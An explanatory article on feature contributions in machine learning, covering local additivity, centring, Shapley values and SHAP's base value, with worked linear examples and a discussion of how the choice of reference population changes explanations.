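# When feature contributions add up to a prediction minus the average prediction: local additivity in linear explanations

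## What a feature contribution is and what it should add up to

In machine learning, a feature contribution is a signed number that measures how much one input to a model raised or lowered one of its predictions. The inputs are called features. In a model of apartment prices, they might be the floor area, the storey, a nearby park and a rule about pets. The model is a function f that takes a list of feature values x and returns a number f(x), the prediction. A local explanation covers a single prediction, often by listing one contribution per feature in the units of the model's output. Experts in finance and medicine are reluctant to trust a model's prediction without an explanation, according to Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*.

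In a made-up example from Christoph Molnar's online chapter *Shapley Values*, a model predicts a price of €300,000 for a 50 m² apartment on the second floor, with a park nearby and a ban on cats. The model's average prediction over all apartments is €310,000. Molnar assigns +€30,000 to the park, +€10,000 to the area, €0 to the floor and −€50,000 to the cat ban. These contributions add up to −€10,000, which is the prediction minus the average prediction. The predicted price is close to the average only because the positive contributions offset most of the negative one.

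### Coefficients, effects and contributions

Contributions are easiest to define for a linear model, which has the form

f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ.

Suppose the apartment model were linear and added €2,000 for each square metre, and suppose the average apartment measured 45 m². The coefficient of area is then €2,000 per square metre, the same for every apartment. Multiplying it by the area of this apartment gives the uncentred effect, €100,000. The contribution is the uncentred effect minus its average over all apartments: €100,000 − €90,000, or €10,000. In symbols, the contribution of feature i is

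φᵢ = βᵢxᵢ − βᵢE[Xᵢ],

where E[Xᵢ] is the feature's average over a reference population, the set of inputs that serves as the standard of comparison. Subtracting the average effect in this way is called centring.

Without centring, a feature's effect depends on where its scale begins. If the model also added €500 for each year in the construction date, an apartment built in 1990 would have an uncentred date effect of €995,000, more than three times its predicted price. Counting years from 1900 instead would reduce that effect to €45,000, and the intercept β₀ would absorb the difference, leaving every prediction unchanged. The contribution is centred, so if the average year of construction is 1980, it is €5,000 whichever starting year is used.

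A feature's contribution also differs from its slope. Štrumbelj and Kononenko take the model f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1, and explain its prediction at x₁ = 1/2, x₂ = 1/3. The contributions are 1 and −1. The prediction and the average prediction are both 4, so the contributions correctly add up to zero even though both features matter. If x₂ is −1/3 instead, its contribution becomes +1, yet raising x₂ would still lower the prediction because its coefficient is still −3. The contribution is positive because this value of x₂ gives a higher prediction than the average value would. *Shapley Values* gives the same warning for all kinds of models, and adds that a contribution does not measure how the prediction would change if the developers dropped the feature and retrained the model.

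### Three uses of the word "additive"

Papers on feature contributions use "additive" to describe models, explanations and an axiom of game theory. These three uses are logically separate.

A model is additive when it is a constant plus a sum of terms that each involve one feature: f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ). Linear models are the simplest case, but the terms can also be curves. The features in an additive model do not interact, so a given floor area makes the same contribution in every apartment, regardless of the storey or the pet rules. As in a linear model, that contribution is fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of fᵢ.

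An explanation is additive when it presents a prediction as a sum of parts. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave this form a definition. They write the explanation as a small model of its own,

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₚzₚ,

in which each zᵢ is a switch: 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The explanation is linear in the switches even where the model is far from linear in its features. A small case comes from Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods. The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ is a pure interaction, since neither feature does anything while the other is zero. Starting from (0, 0), the prediction at (1, 1) rises from 0 to 1, and a Shapley explanation credits each feature with 1/2. So a model that is not additive can have an additive explanation with an exact total.

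An explanation can be additive without its contributions summing to that total. Lundberg and Lee require only that the sum approximate the prediction, and treat an exact match as a further property. LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, produces additive explanations, but its usual settings don't guarantee that the contributions sum to the right number.

The axiom of additivity requires that when two games, or here two models, are added together, a feature's contribution in the combined model equals the sum of its contributions in the two originals. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists this requirement as linearity. Because a random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, an analyst can compute a feature's Shapley value in each tree and average the results. But the axiom does not constrain what the contributions to a single prediction add up to. A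 method that gave every feature of every model a contribution of zero would satisfy it.

### The total and its names

The property that Molnar's apartment illustrates is

φ₁ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)],

where E[f(X)] is the model's average prediction over the reference population. Local additivity is a convenient name for it. Moved to the other side, the average becomes a base value from which the contributions lead up or down to the prediction. The developers of SHAP, the software that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work, test the equality in that arrangement: the code in SHAP's *Explaining a model that uses standardized features* adds the base values to the summed contributions and checks the result against the model's predictions.

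For a linear model with centred contributions, the identity holds because the intercept cancels. For other models, it is a requirement that the explanation method has to meet, and researchers who reached this requirement by different routes gave it different names. Three of the names in the following table come from work on neural networks. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's slopes along a path between two inputs, while DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass credit backwards through the network's layers.

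| Name | Where it comes from | What the contributions sum to |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Game theory, Shapley values | The worth of the full coalition; for predictions, f(x) − E[f(X)] |
| Local accuracy | SHAP | f(x) − φ₀, where φ₀ is the average prediction |
| Completeness | Integrated Gradients | f(x) − f(r), for one baseline input r |
| Summation-to-delta | DeepLIFT | f(x) − f(r), for one baseline input r |
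| Layer-wise conservation | Layer-wise relevance propagation | f(x) |

Sarpong and Commey treat local accuracy, completeness and efficiency as one property. This is fair algebraically, since in each case the contributions sum to the prediction minus a starting number, but the starting numbers differ. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT use the model's output for one chosen input, such as a black image or a list of zeros, and that output need not be close to any average. In layer-wise relevance propagation, the contributions sum to the whole prediction, so the starting number is effectively zero. That sum equals the difference from a baseline only if the model's output at the baseline is zero.

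Two explanations of the same prediction can both satisfy "efficiency" and have different totals, because the base value, the average subtracted from the prediction, can differ. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010), for example, defines the base value as the model's average over all possible combinations of feature values, with each combination weighted equally, however rare it is in the data.

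### Coalitions and the Shapley value

When features interact, there is no coefficient to centre. Earlier general methods instead varied one feature at a time, held the others fixed, and took the average change in the prediction as that feature's contribution. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's counterexample is the expression "x₁ OR x₂", which equals 1 if at least one input is 1. When both inputs are 1, changing either one alone leaves the output at 1, so both features receive a contribution of zero. But if each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average output is 3/4, so the contributions should add up to 1/4 rather than 0.

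The remedy is to vary features in groups. A coalition S is a subset of features that keep the values of the input under explanation while the others vary over the reference population. Let v(S) be the average prediction under those conditions. With no features in the coalition, everything varies and v is the average prediction, E[f(X)]. With all of them in, nothing varies and v is the prediction f(x). (Game theorists set the worth of the empty coalition to zero, which here means subtracting E[f(X)] from every v(S). The formulas below use only differences, so the subtraction makes no difference to them.)

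For the apartment, Molnar shows a single step of the calculation. The coalition consists of the park and the area, and a second apartment drawn at random from the data supplies the missing values. With the cat ban in force the model predicts €310,000; with the donor's value, which happens to allow cats, it predicts €320,000. In this draw the ban therefore adds −€10,000. Other donors and other coalitions give other figures, and the Shapley value is their weighted average:

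φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out feature i, where |S| is the number of features in S and p is the number of features in the model. The second bracket is the change in the average prediction when feature i joins the coalition. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the members of S would come before i if the features joined one at a time in random order. With four features, the cat ban can join eight coalitions. The empty coalition and the coalition of the other three features each have weight 1/4, and the other six each have weight 1/12.

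This reading of the weights leads to an equivalent definition, in which a feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes on joining, over all p! orders. It also shows why the total always matches. Take any one order, say park, area, floor, cat ban. The changes along it are

v(park) − v(nothing),
v(park, area) − v(park),
v(park, area, floor) − v(park, area),
v(all four) − v(park, area, floor).

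When we add the changes, each intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel and leave only v(all four) − v(nothing), which is f(x) − E[f(X)]. This is called a telescoping sum. The other orders have different steps but the same start and end values, so their changes have the same sum, and averaging over orders doesn't change it.

In the OR example, if the first feature is added before the second, it raises the average output from 3/4 to 1, and the second adds nothing. In the other order, the second feature contributes the whole 1/4. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/8, and these contributions add up to the 1/4 that varying one feature at a time had missed.

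The argument holds for any model and any way of varying the absent features, so long as the empty coalition yields the base value and the full one yields the prediction. It also holds without averaging over orders, because the changes along any single order already add up to the prediction minus the base value. The breakDown method relies on this, adding features one by one and starting with the largest contributor. It is faster than the Shapley value, but its results depend on which features are already in the coalition. In the OR example, a single order gives one feature 1/4 and the other nothing, although the two play identical roles.

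The averaging treats features fairly, in the sense of two further axioms. Under symmetry, features that change the value of every coalition equally receive equal credit. Under the dummy axiom, a feature that never changes the value of any coalition receives no credit. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that the rule above is the only one that satisfies these two axioms together with efficiency and additivity.

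Exact calculation is rarely practical because the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead estimate each contribution from a random sample of orders and donor inputs. Because they sample separately for each feature, the intermediate predictions no longer cancel within each draw, and the estimated contributions add up to the total only approximately, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows.

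### How the idea developed

The centred effect βᵢxᵢ − βᵢE[Xᵢ] predates its use in machine learning. Štrumbelj and Kononenko call it "situational importance" and trace it to the political scientist Christopher Achen's 1982 book on regression. Statisticians cite Achen for a different measure. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, describes it as "level importance", a coefficient times the feature's mean, which is the quantity that centring subtracts.

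Averaging over orders also has roots in regression. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed it in 1980 to divide up R², the share of variation in the data that a model accounts for. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, credits Stufken with showing in 1992 that their measure is a Shapley value. The measure ranks features across a whole dataset, whereas Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the same calculation to individual predictions. In 2009 they retrained the classifier for every subset of features. Their 2010 paper replaced the retraining with averages over the absent features, and their later article also covered regression models.

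LIME followed in 2016 from a separate line of work. Staniak and Biecek, in *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages* (2018), describe it as fitting an interpretable model locally around the prediction being explained, which involves no game theory. Also in 2016, Lundberg and Lee set out to extend Štrumbelj's method to a wider range of techniques in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*. Their 2017 SHAP paper then placed LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and three earlier Shapley methods in a single additive class. They proved that, for a fixed definition of an absent feature, only the Shapley values in that class satisfy local accuracy and two other conditions. The first is that absent features receive no credit, and the second, called consistency, restricts how credit may change when the model changes.

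## Why the sum is exact for a linear model

For a linear model, local additivity takes a few lines of algebra and one fact about averages. Start by adding up the centred contributions:

φ₁ + … + φₚ

= β₁(x₁ − E[X₁]) + … + βₚ(xₚ − E[Xₚ])

= (β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ) − (β₁E[X₁] + … + βₚE[Xₚ])

= (β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ) − (β₀ + β₁E[X₁] + … + βₚE[Xₚ])

= f(x) − E[f(X)].

The third line multiplies out the products and regroups them. The fourth line adds the intercept β₀ to both brackets, as Molnar also does in *Shapley Values*. The second bracket is subtracted, so the two copies of β₀ cancel and the sum stays the same. The first bracket is now the prediction f(x).

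The last line holds if the second bracket is the average prediction, which follows from the fact about averages. The reference population can be written as a table with one row per input and one column per term of the model. The average prediction is the average of the row sums. Adding the column averages gives the same number, because both methods add up the same entries and divide by the same count. This property is called linearity of expectation. It holds regardless of which values share a row, so the features do not have to be independent.

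Take the model f(x₁, x₂) = 20 + 2x₁ − 3x₂, with feature averages of 10 and 4, and explain its prediction at (12, 3):

| | Intercept | x₁ term | x₂ term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction at (12, 3) | 20 | 24 | −9 | 35 |
| Average prediction | 20 | 20 | −12 | 28 |
| Difference | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The contributions in the bottom row, 4 and 3, add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, 35 − 28. The second feature has a negative coefficient but a positive contribution, because its value of 3 is below the average of 4.

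To see that dependence is harmless, suppose the reference population consists of just three inputs, (8, 2), (10, 4) and (12, 6), so that the features rise together. The predictions are 30, 28 and 26. Now pair the same values the other way round, as (8, 6), (10, 4) and (12, 2). The predictions become 18, 28 and 38. They are far more spread out, but the average is 28 in both cases. (Lundberg and Lee do assume independent features when they derive these contributions. They need the assumption to show that the contributions are Shapley values under their definition of an absent feature, which is a separate matter from the total.)

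A linear model's average prediction is therefore also its prediction for the average input, so f(10, 4) is 28. According to its documentation, SHAP's linear explainer uses only the means and covariances of the background data, and a user can supply those instead of the data. If the user treats the features as independent, only the means are needed.

In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's model 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, from the previous section, both features average zero, so centring subtracts nothing. The contributions of 1 and −1 that cancel at (1/2, 1/3) are the same as the uncentred effects. They plot the two contributions as lines on one graph. A reader can read off the contribution for each feature's value and add both to the average prediction of 4 to get the model's prediction. Statisticians call such a chart a nomogram, and earlier researchers had drawn them for logistic regression, naive Bayes classifiers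 and several other additive models.

### Moving the zero point

Uncentred effects also have an exact total. In the worked example they are 24 and −9, which add up to 15, the prediction minus the intercept (35 − 20). Exactness alone is therefore no reason to centre. But uncentred effects are measured from the intercept, which depends on where each scale begins, as with the construction dates in the previous section.

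Suppose a new database stores x₁ as x₁ + 100. The intercept becomes −180, and the uncentred effect of the first feature jumps from 24 to 224. The total jumps from 15 to 215, and it is still exact, since 35 − (−180) is 215. The contribution is 2 × (112 − 110), which is 4 as before. The same happens for a shift of any size c:

β(x + c) − βE[X + c] = β(x − E[X]).

A feature's contribution stays the same even when a conversion changes the unit as well as the zero point. Suppose a model of bicycle rentals adds 9 rentals for each degree Celsius, and the temperature is 20 °C on a given day and 15 °C on average. Temperature then contributes 9 × 5, or 45 rentals. In Fahrenheit, the coefficient is 5, the day's temperature is 68 °F and the average is 59 °F, so the contribution is 5 × 9, again 45 rentals. The uncentred effect, however, changes from 9 × 20, or 180 rentals, to 5 × 68, or 340.

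*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) nevertheless describes an uncentred effect, the coefficient times the feature value, as a natural local attribution for linear regression. The paper's features run from 0 to 1, and its linear models have no intercept, so the effects add up to the whole prediction. Uncentred effects seem reasonable when zero means that something is absent, as with the number of times a word appears in an email, but much less so for a temperature or a year.

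The centred and uncentred conventions differ only in their baseline. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) measures the contributions in a linear model from the prediction for a baseline input r. The contributions are βᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), and they sum to f(x) − f(r) for any r. Setting every rᵢ to the feature's average gives the centred contributions, and setting every rᵢ to zero gives the uncentred effects. A baseline that represents a real situation gives the same contributions after a change of scale, because its values are converted along with the data. The contributions from a baseline of zeros can change if it stays at zero when the data are converted.

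Categorical features have the same problem in a less visible form. A linear model cannot multiply the name of a district by a coefficient, so analysts replace the name with columns of zeros and ones. Each district has its own column except one, the reference level, whose effect the model fixes at zero. (The reference level has nothing to do with the reference population.) Suppose half of a city's apartments are in the centre, 30% in the east and 20% in the west. Relative to the west, the model adds €40,000 for the centre and €10,000 for the east. If the analyst makes the centre the reference level instead, the model has to subtract €30,000 for the east and €40,000 for the west, with a higher intercept to compensate. For an apartment in the centre, the two versions compare as follows:

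| | West as reference level | Centre as reference level |
|---|---|---|
| Uncentred effect of the district | €40,000 | €0 |
| Average effect of the district | €23,000 | −€17,000 |
| Contribution of the district | €17,000 | €17,000 |

The location's contribution is the same in both versions, but someone reading the uncentred effects in the second would conclude that the location had no effect on the price.

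If the formula is applied to each column separately, the contributions depend on the reference level. With the west as the reference level, the centre column contributes €20,000 and the east column −€3,000. With the centre as the reference level, the east column contributes €9,000 and the west column €8,000, so the apartment gets a positive contribution for each district it is not in. Only the sum over the columns, €17,000, does not depend on the coding. An analyst who wants one number for the district should report that sum.

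### From straight lines to curves

The derivation holds for every additive model because it doesn't require each term to be linear. Replacing βᵢxᵢ with fᵢ(xᵢ) throughout, the same steps show that the contributions fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)] add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], even if the features are not independent.

Shapley values give the same contributions if the absent features vary independently of the ones in the coalition. When feature i joins a coalition, every other feature's term stays the same, whether that feature is already in the coalition or still varying. Those terms cancel in the difference, leaving fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)] for every coalition. Averaging over the orders in which features join therefore doesn't change the result. Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved this agreement for the average contribution of a feature value under their method, so analysts could adopt the general method and keep the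 charts they already used for additive models.

A linear model's average prediction equals its prediction at the average inputs, but this is generally not true when a feature's effect is curved. If the worked example is changed to f(x₁, x₂) = 20 + x₁² − 3x₂, and x₁ is 8 for half the population and 12 for the other half, then x₁ still averages 10, but x₁² averages 104, not 100. At (12, 3) the prediction is 155, and the average prediction is 112. x₁ contributes 144 − 104 = 40 and x₂ contributes 3, as before, which add up to 155 − 112 = 43.

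An analyst who used the average input instead would credit the first feature with 44 and get a total of 47. That total is also exact, but it is measured from f(10, 4) = 108, which is not the average prediction. An additive model's base value depends on each feature's distribution, not just its mean, but it doesn't depend on how the features vary together.

### What makes the split unique

We can learn very little about the individual contributions from a matching total. In the linear example, 7 and 0 would add up to 7, and so would 100 and −93. Even a rule that gets the total right for every input need not be sensible. For example, a rule could divide f(x) − E[f(X)] equally among the features, which assigns 3.5 to each feature at (12, 3). This rule matches the total for every input and every model, and each feature's share averages zero over the population. Its flaw is that the first feature's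 share changes whenever the second feature does, although the two do not interact.

Requiring each contribution to depend only on its own feature's value rules out the equal split but still leaves some freedom. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) point out in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that for any constant Δ, the terms f₁(x₁) + Δ and f₂(x₂) − Δ have the same sum as f₁(x₁) and f₂(x₂). With Δ = 10, the contributions in the example become 14 and −7. Requiring every term to average zero over the reference population removes this freedom, because adding a nonzero constant to a term shifts its average away from zero.

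Together the two requirements leave only one possible split. To prove it, suppose there were two:

f(x) = c + φ₁(x₁) + … + φₚ(xₚ) = c′ + φ′₁(x₁) + … + φ′ₚ(xₚ),

where every term averages zero. Let dᵢ be the difference φᵢ − φ′ᵢ. Subtracting one version from the other gives

d₁(x₁) + … + dₚ(xₚ) = c′ − c for every input x.

If x₁ changes while the other features stay fixed, the right-hand side and d₂ to dₚ do not change, so d₁ must be constant. Since d₁ is the difference of two terms that each average zero, it also averages zero, so the constant is zero. The same argument works for each of the other features, so the two splits have the same terms, and c = c′. The zero-average condition also determines the base value, because the terms vanish when either split is averaged over the population, leaving c = E[f(X)].

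The proof changes one feature at a time, so the two versions have to match for every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur in the data. This is a fair assumption for a fixed model, which can be evaluated at any input, but a bigger one when someone is still choosing a model. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every row of the data, then 2x₁ − 3x₂, −x₁ and −x₂ fit the data equally well. Each model has its own unique contributions, and the three sets differ in which features matter.

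Zhang and colleagues show this with a less extreme simulation. They generated an outcome from three of seven features, X₁, X₅ and X₆, and made X₅ almost equal to the square of X₃. They trained neural additive models, which fit a small neural network to each feature and add up the outputs. The typical error on new data (the root-mean-square error) was 0.528 with the three true features and 0.539 with X₃ in place of X₅. Random noise alone accounts for about 0.5. A developer would have little reason to choose between the models on accuracy, and the contributions add up exactly in both, but a contribution is assigned to X₅ in one and to X₃ in the other. Weaker dependence between features need not be a problem. *Minimax Additive Regression under Unknown Dependent Designs* (2026) cites conditions under which the centred terms of an additive model remain unique even though the features are related.

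When features interact, no set of one-feature terms can reproduce the model, and the question of uniqueness comes back for the interaction terms. *SCAN* (2026) gives a small example:

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2).

Both sides are the same function, but the term for x₁ alone rises with x₁ on the left and falls on the right. A stricter zero-average rule fixes this by requiring a term for two features to average zero over either one while the other is held fixed. If both features average zero, the left side meets this rule but the right side does not, because x₁(x₂ + 2) averages to 2x₁ over x₂, and that 2x₁ belongs in the term for x₁ alone. *Factorized Scheduling Principle* (2026) proves that constraints of this kind make a decomposition into one-feature and two-feature terms unique.

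Shapley values build on this decomposition, which statisticians call the functional ANOVA. Herren and Hahn (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, show that a feature's contribution combines the terms that include that feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's formula divides each interaction term equally among its features. If the two features in the *SCAN* example are independent and each average zero, the one-feature terms at (1, 2) are 1 and 2, and the interaction term is 2. Each feature gets half of the interaction term, so the contributions are 2 and 3. They add up to 5, which is the prediction minus the average prediction of zero.

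### The intercept slip in the SHAP paper

The paper that introduced SHAP gets the base value of a linear model wrong. In Corollary 1, Lundberg and Lee consider a linear model with coefficients wⱼ and intercept b. They give the contributions correctly as wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), but they print the base value as φ₀ = b. For the worked example, that means starting at 20 and adding 4 and 3, which gives 27. The prediction is 35. The correct base value is

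φ₀ = b + w₁E[x₁] + … + wₚE[xₚ],

which is 20 + 20 − 12, or 28. The corollary in effect mixes two conventions. An intercept of 20 goes with the uncentred effects of 24 and −9, and an average prediction of 28 goes with the centred contributions of 4 and 3. Either pair adds up to 35.

Setting φ₀ = b is almost certainly a slip, because it conflicts with the rest of the paper. With φ₀ = b, explanations of linear models would generally fail local accuracy, the first of the paper's three properties. A figure caption gives the base value as the expected prediction when no features are known. In its statement of local accuracy, the conference proceedings version defines φ₀ as the model's output with all features missing. An earlier preprint by Lundberg and Lee lacks that definition, but φ₀ = b appears in both versions.

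The conference's reviewers did not catch it either, though they read the paper closely enough to find other mistakes. One reviewer of Lundberg and Lee found a counterexample to an algorithm for explaining maximum functions. Another came close to catching it when asking about Corollary 1. This reviewer wrote that if a linear model's features are all 0 or 1, the method should return the same model, but it doesn't because E[xⱼ] is not zero. The objection concerns the choice of baseline. If half the population has a feature, an input that has it receives a contribution of wⱼ/2 relative to the average. With a baseline input of zeros, the contribution would be wⱼ and the base value would be b, as the reviewer expected.

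The slip is easy to miss because it often has no effect. If every feature averages zero, the extra terms are zero and the intercept equals the average prediction. This is the case in the example in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's article, where the intercept and the average prediction are both 4. Lundberg and Lee cite that article as an earlier source for the corollary. Features also average zero when the analyst has standardised them, provided that the same data serve as the reference population. A programmer who tested the printed formula on such data would find that the totals matched. On other data, the totals would usually all be off by the same amount, 8 in the worked example, but the contributions and their ranking would still be right.

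SHAP's source code does not contain the mistake. Its linear explainer multiplies each coefficient by the mean of its feature, sums the products, adds the intercept and stores the result as the expected value. The library does use an intercept as the base value in one case, when its explainer for additive models is given an explainable boosting classifier (a model built from many small decision trees) and no background data. This shortcut is correct if the model's terms average zero over the population that the user wants to compare against.

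## Which average prediction is subtracted

The base value is an average over a reference population, and the analyst chooses that population. In the linear example from the previous section, f(x₁, x₂) = 20 + 2x₁ − 3x₂, the features average 10 and 4. Suppose the analyst instead compares the same input, (12, 3), with a population in which x₁ averages 14 and x₂ still averages 4. The model and its prediction of 35 stay the same, but the explanation changes:

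| | Averages of 10 and 4 | Averages of 14 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 28 | 36 |
| Contribution of x₁ | 4 | −4 |
| Contribution of x₂ | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | −1 |

Both explanations are correct. The first explains why the prediction is 7 above the average of 28, and the second explains why it is 1 below the average of 36. The contribution of x₁ changes sign because its value, 12, is high in the first population and low in the second.

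In a linear model, changing the reference population shifts a feature's contribution by the same amount for every input. Here the shift is 2 × (10 − 14), or −8. The difference between a feature's contributions for two inputs therefore stays the same. If floor area contributes €6,000 more to one apartment's price than to another's, it does so whichever population the analyst picks. But the shift can reverse the sign of a contribution, and it can change which feature ranks first in an explanation. In a model where features interact, the size of the shift also depends on the input.

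Molnar shows the effect on real data in *Shapley Values*. A random forest predicts the probability that a penguin is female. It gives 0.21 for one male Adélie, while the average over all the penguins in the data is 0.51. Compared with all the penguins, most of this one's features point to male, but its bill length makes the largest contribution towards female. Adélies have shorter bills than the other two species in the data, and females have shorter bills than males, so a male Adélie's bill can look like a female's when all three species are included. When Molnar compares the penguin only with other Adélies, body weight becomes the main reason for the low probability.

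*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) accordingly treats the reference population as part of the definition of a contribution. *RelShap* (2026) calls the effect of the choice negligible, but only for the choice between a model's training data and the full dataset, which it assumes have the same distribution. Two large samples from one population have nearly the same averages, whereas all penguins and Adélie penguins do not. *RelShap* itself cites work by Laberge and colleagues on how manipulated background data can badly distort SHAP explanations. In the linear example, an analyst could easily hide the role of x₁ by picking a population in which x₁ averages 12. The contribution of x₁ would be zero, and the contributions would still add up to the prediction minus that population's average prediction.

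### The average prediction and the prediction for the average input

In a linear model, the average prediction, E[f(X)], equals the prediction for the average input, f(E[X]). The two generally differ when a feature's effect is curved.

For f(x) = x², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the prediction for the average input is 0² = 0. The average prediction is E[x²], which equals the variance, 1, because the mean is 0. The lowest possible prediction is at x = 0. The contribution of x there is −1 if we subtract the average prediction, but 0 if we subtract the prediction for the average input, which doesn't show that this prediction is unusually low.

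Interactions can also make the average prediction differ from the prediction for the average input. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the average prediction is the product of the two feature averages plus the covariance of the features, which measures how much they vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, the two predictions are equal even though the model is not linear. If both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, the average prediction is 0.8 and the prediction for the average input is 0. So for a model with interactions, unlike an additive one, the base value depends on how the features vary together.

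An average input may also be impossible. If half of a city's apartments ban cats, the average apartment has a value of 0.5 for the cat ban. A linear model can use that value, but a decision tree has to send the apartment down one branch, so its prediction is either the one for a ban or the one for no ban.

Using a single baseline input is fast because each coalition then needs only one prediction. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely have a neutral point, so choosing zeros, means or medians as the baseline can lead to very different contributions.

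### Average predictions and average outcomes

People often read the base value as the average of the real quantity, such as the average sale price of apartments. For a linear model, that reading is correct if the developer fitted the model by least squares with an intercept and the reference population is the training data.

Least squares picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of the squared errors, Σ(y − f(x))², where y is the observed outcome. At the minimum, a small change in the intercept β₀ cannot reduce the sum, so the derivative with respect to β₀ is zero:

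−2 Σ(y − f(x)) = 0.

The errors therefore add up to zero, which means that the predictions and the outcomes have the same sum and the same average.

Without an intercept, this argument fails. Suppose the data are two points (x, y), (1, 3) and (2, 4). The least-squares line through the origin has slope (1 × 3 + 2 × 4) / (1² + 2²) = 2.2. Its predictions are 2.2 and 4.4, which average 3.3, while the outcomes average 3.5. With an intercept, the least-squares line is 2 + x, which passes through both points, so the predictions also average 3.5.

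The match can also fail on other data. If prices have risen by a tenth since the developer trained the apartment model, the average prediction for this year's apartments will be well below their average price. Local additivity will still hold, because it concerns only the model's output. Other kinds of model, such as random forests, need not match the average outcome even on their training data. (Logistic regression with an intercept does, for probabilities but not for log-odds.)

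### When the reference population is a sample

Software often uses fewer reference inputs than the analyst supplies. According to its documentation, SHAP's standard tool for tabular background data uses at most 100 rows by default and draws a sample if the dataset is larger. A larger background takes longer to run, and the documentation lists 1 to 1,000 rows as normally reasonable.

Sampling affects even linear models, whose contributions an analyst can check by hand, because SHAP centres each effect on the feature's mean in the background data. Suppose that x₁ in the worked example has a standard deviation of 5 in a dataset of many thousands of rows. The mean of 100 random rows typically differs from the full dataset's mean by 5/√100, or 0.5, and the coefficient doubles this to an error of 1 in the contribution. The contribution is 4 when calculated from all the rows, but software using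 the sample might give 3 or 5. Checking the total will not reveal the cause, because the software calculates the base value from the same 100 rows, which makes the explanation exact for that sample.

In 2024, SHAP's developers discussed whether to tell users about this. CloseChoice (2024) proposed a visible warning in *improve transparency concerning background samples*, arguing that it was bad practice to change the user's input without at least a message. A reviewer replied that sampling was normal behaviour and probably happened in most runs, so a warning each time would be excessive. In the same discussion, a user of SHAP's explainer for tree models reported that the software cut the background to 100 rows whatever they tried, then used those rows to calculate the base value. CloseChoice answered that this should not happen and asked for an example that reproduced it. According to SHAP's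 *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026, records a message when it samples the background data. The message is at the "info" level, which Python does not display by default. Users can avoid the problem by setting a higher limit.

Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, measured how much sampling affects the contributions for a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Hentschel explained the network's outputs using 100 randomly drawn reference images, then repeated this 1,000 times with a new draw each time, keeping the network and the explained images the same. The contributions changed by about 10% of their typical size from draw to draw. On average, two draws shared about 92% of their ten most important pixels. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger samples helped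 for one deep learning model on one dataset, and recommends using as many rows as is practical, even the whole training set.

Another way to save time is to group similar rows into clusters and keep only the centre of each. In *Explain Predictions*, a discussion on the code-sharing site GitHub, a user noticed that the base value differed slightly from the average predicted probability. According to the reply, SHAP had averaged over the cluster centres instead of all 303 rows of reference data.

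The discrepancy is systematic. Each cluster centre is the average input of its group, and the prediction at an average input can differ from the average prediction. For f(x) = x² and a normally distributed x with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, splitting the population at zero gives two clusters with centres at about −0.8 and 0.8. The prediction at both centres is about 0.64, so the base value is 0.64, while the average prediction is 1. Adding clusters narrows the gap, but drawing more data does not. A linear model has no gap as long as each centre is weighted by the size of its cluster. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* makes the general point that random samples approximate the contributions for the original data, while cluster centres lead to the contributions for a different, compressed population.

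### Comparing with similar inputs

The whole dataset is the usual reference population, and it suits a developer who wants to know how a prediction differs from the model's typical output. It is less suited to describing what the model does near one input. For this purpose, Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, proposed Neighbourhood SHAP in 2021. Their method gives each reference input a weight that falls with its distance D from the explained input, for example

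exp(−D²/σ²).

The bandwidth σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The contributions now add up to the prediction minus the average prediction in the neighbourhood.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explain a model's prediction of bicycle rentals on a hot day (0.82 on a temperature scale where the median day is 0.50). Temperature makes a positive contribution when the day is compared with all days, but a negative one when it is compared with similar days. The data support both results. The correlation between temperature and rentals is +0.47 across all days, but −0.08 among days within 0.05 of this one's temperature. Warm weather attracts cyclists, and very hot weather seems to put some of them off, although a correlation of −0.08 is weak evidence by itself. In housing data from Boston, the contribution of the share of lower-status residents changes sign in the same way. The share's correlation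 with house values is −0.76 overall and +0.15 among areas with nearly the same share as the area being explained.

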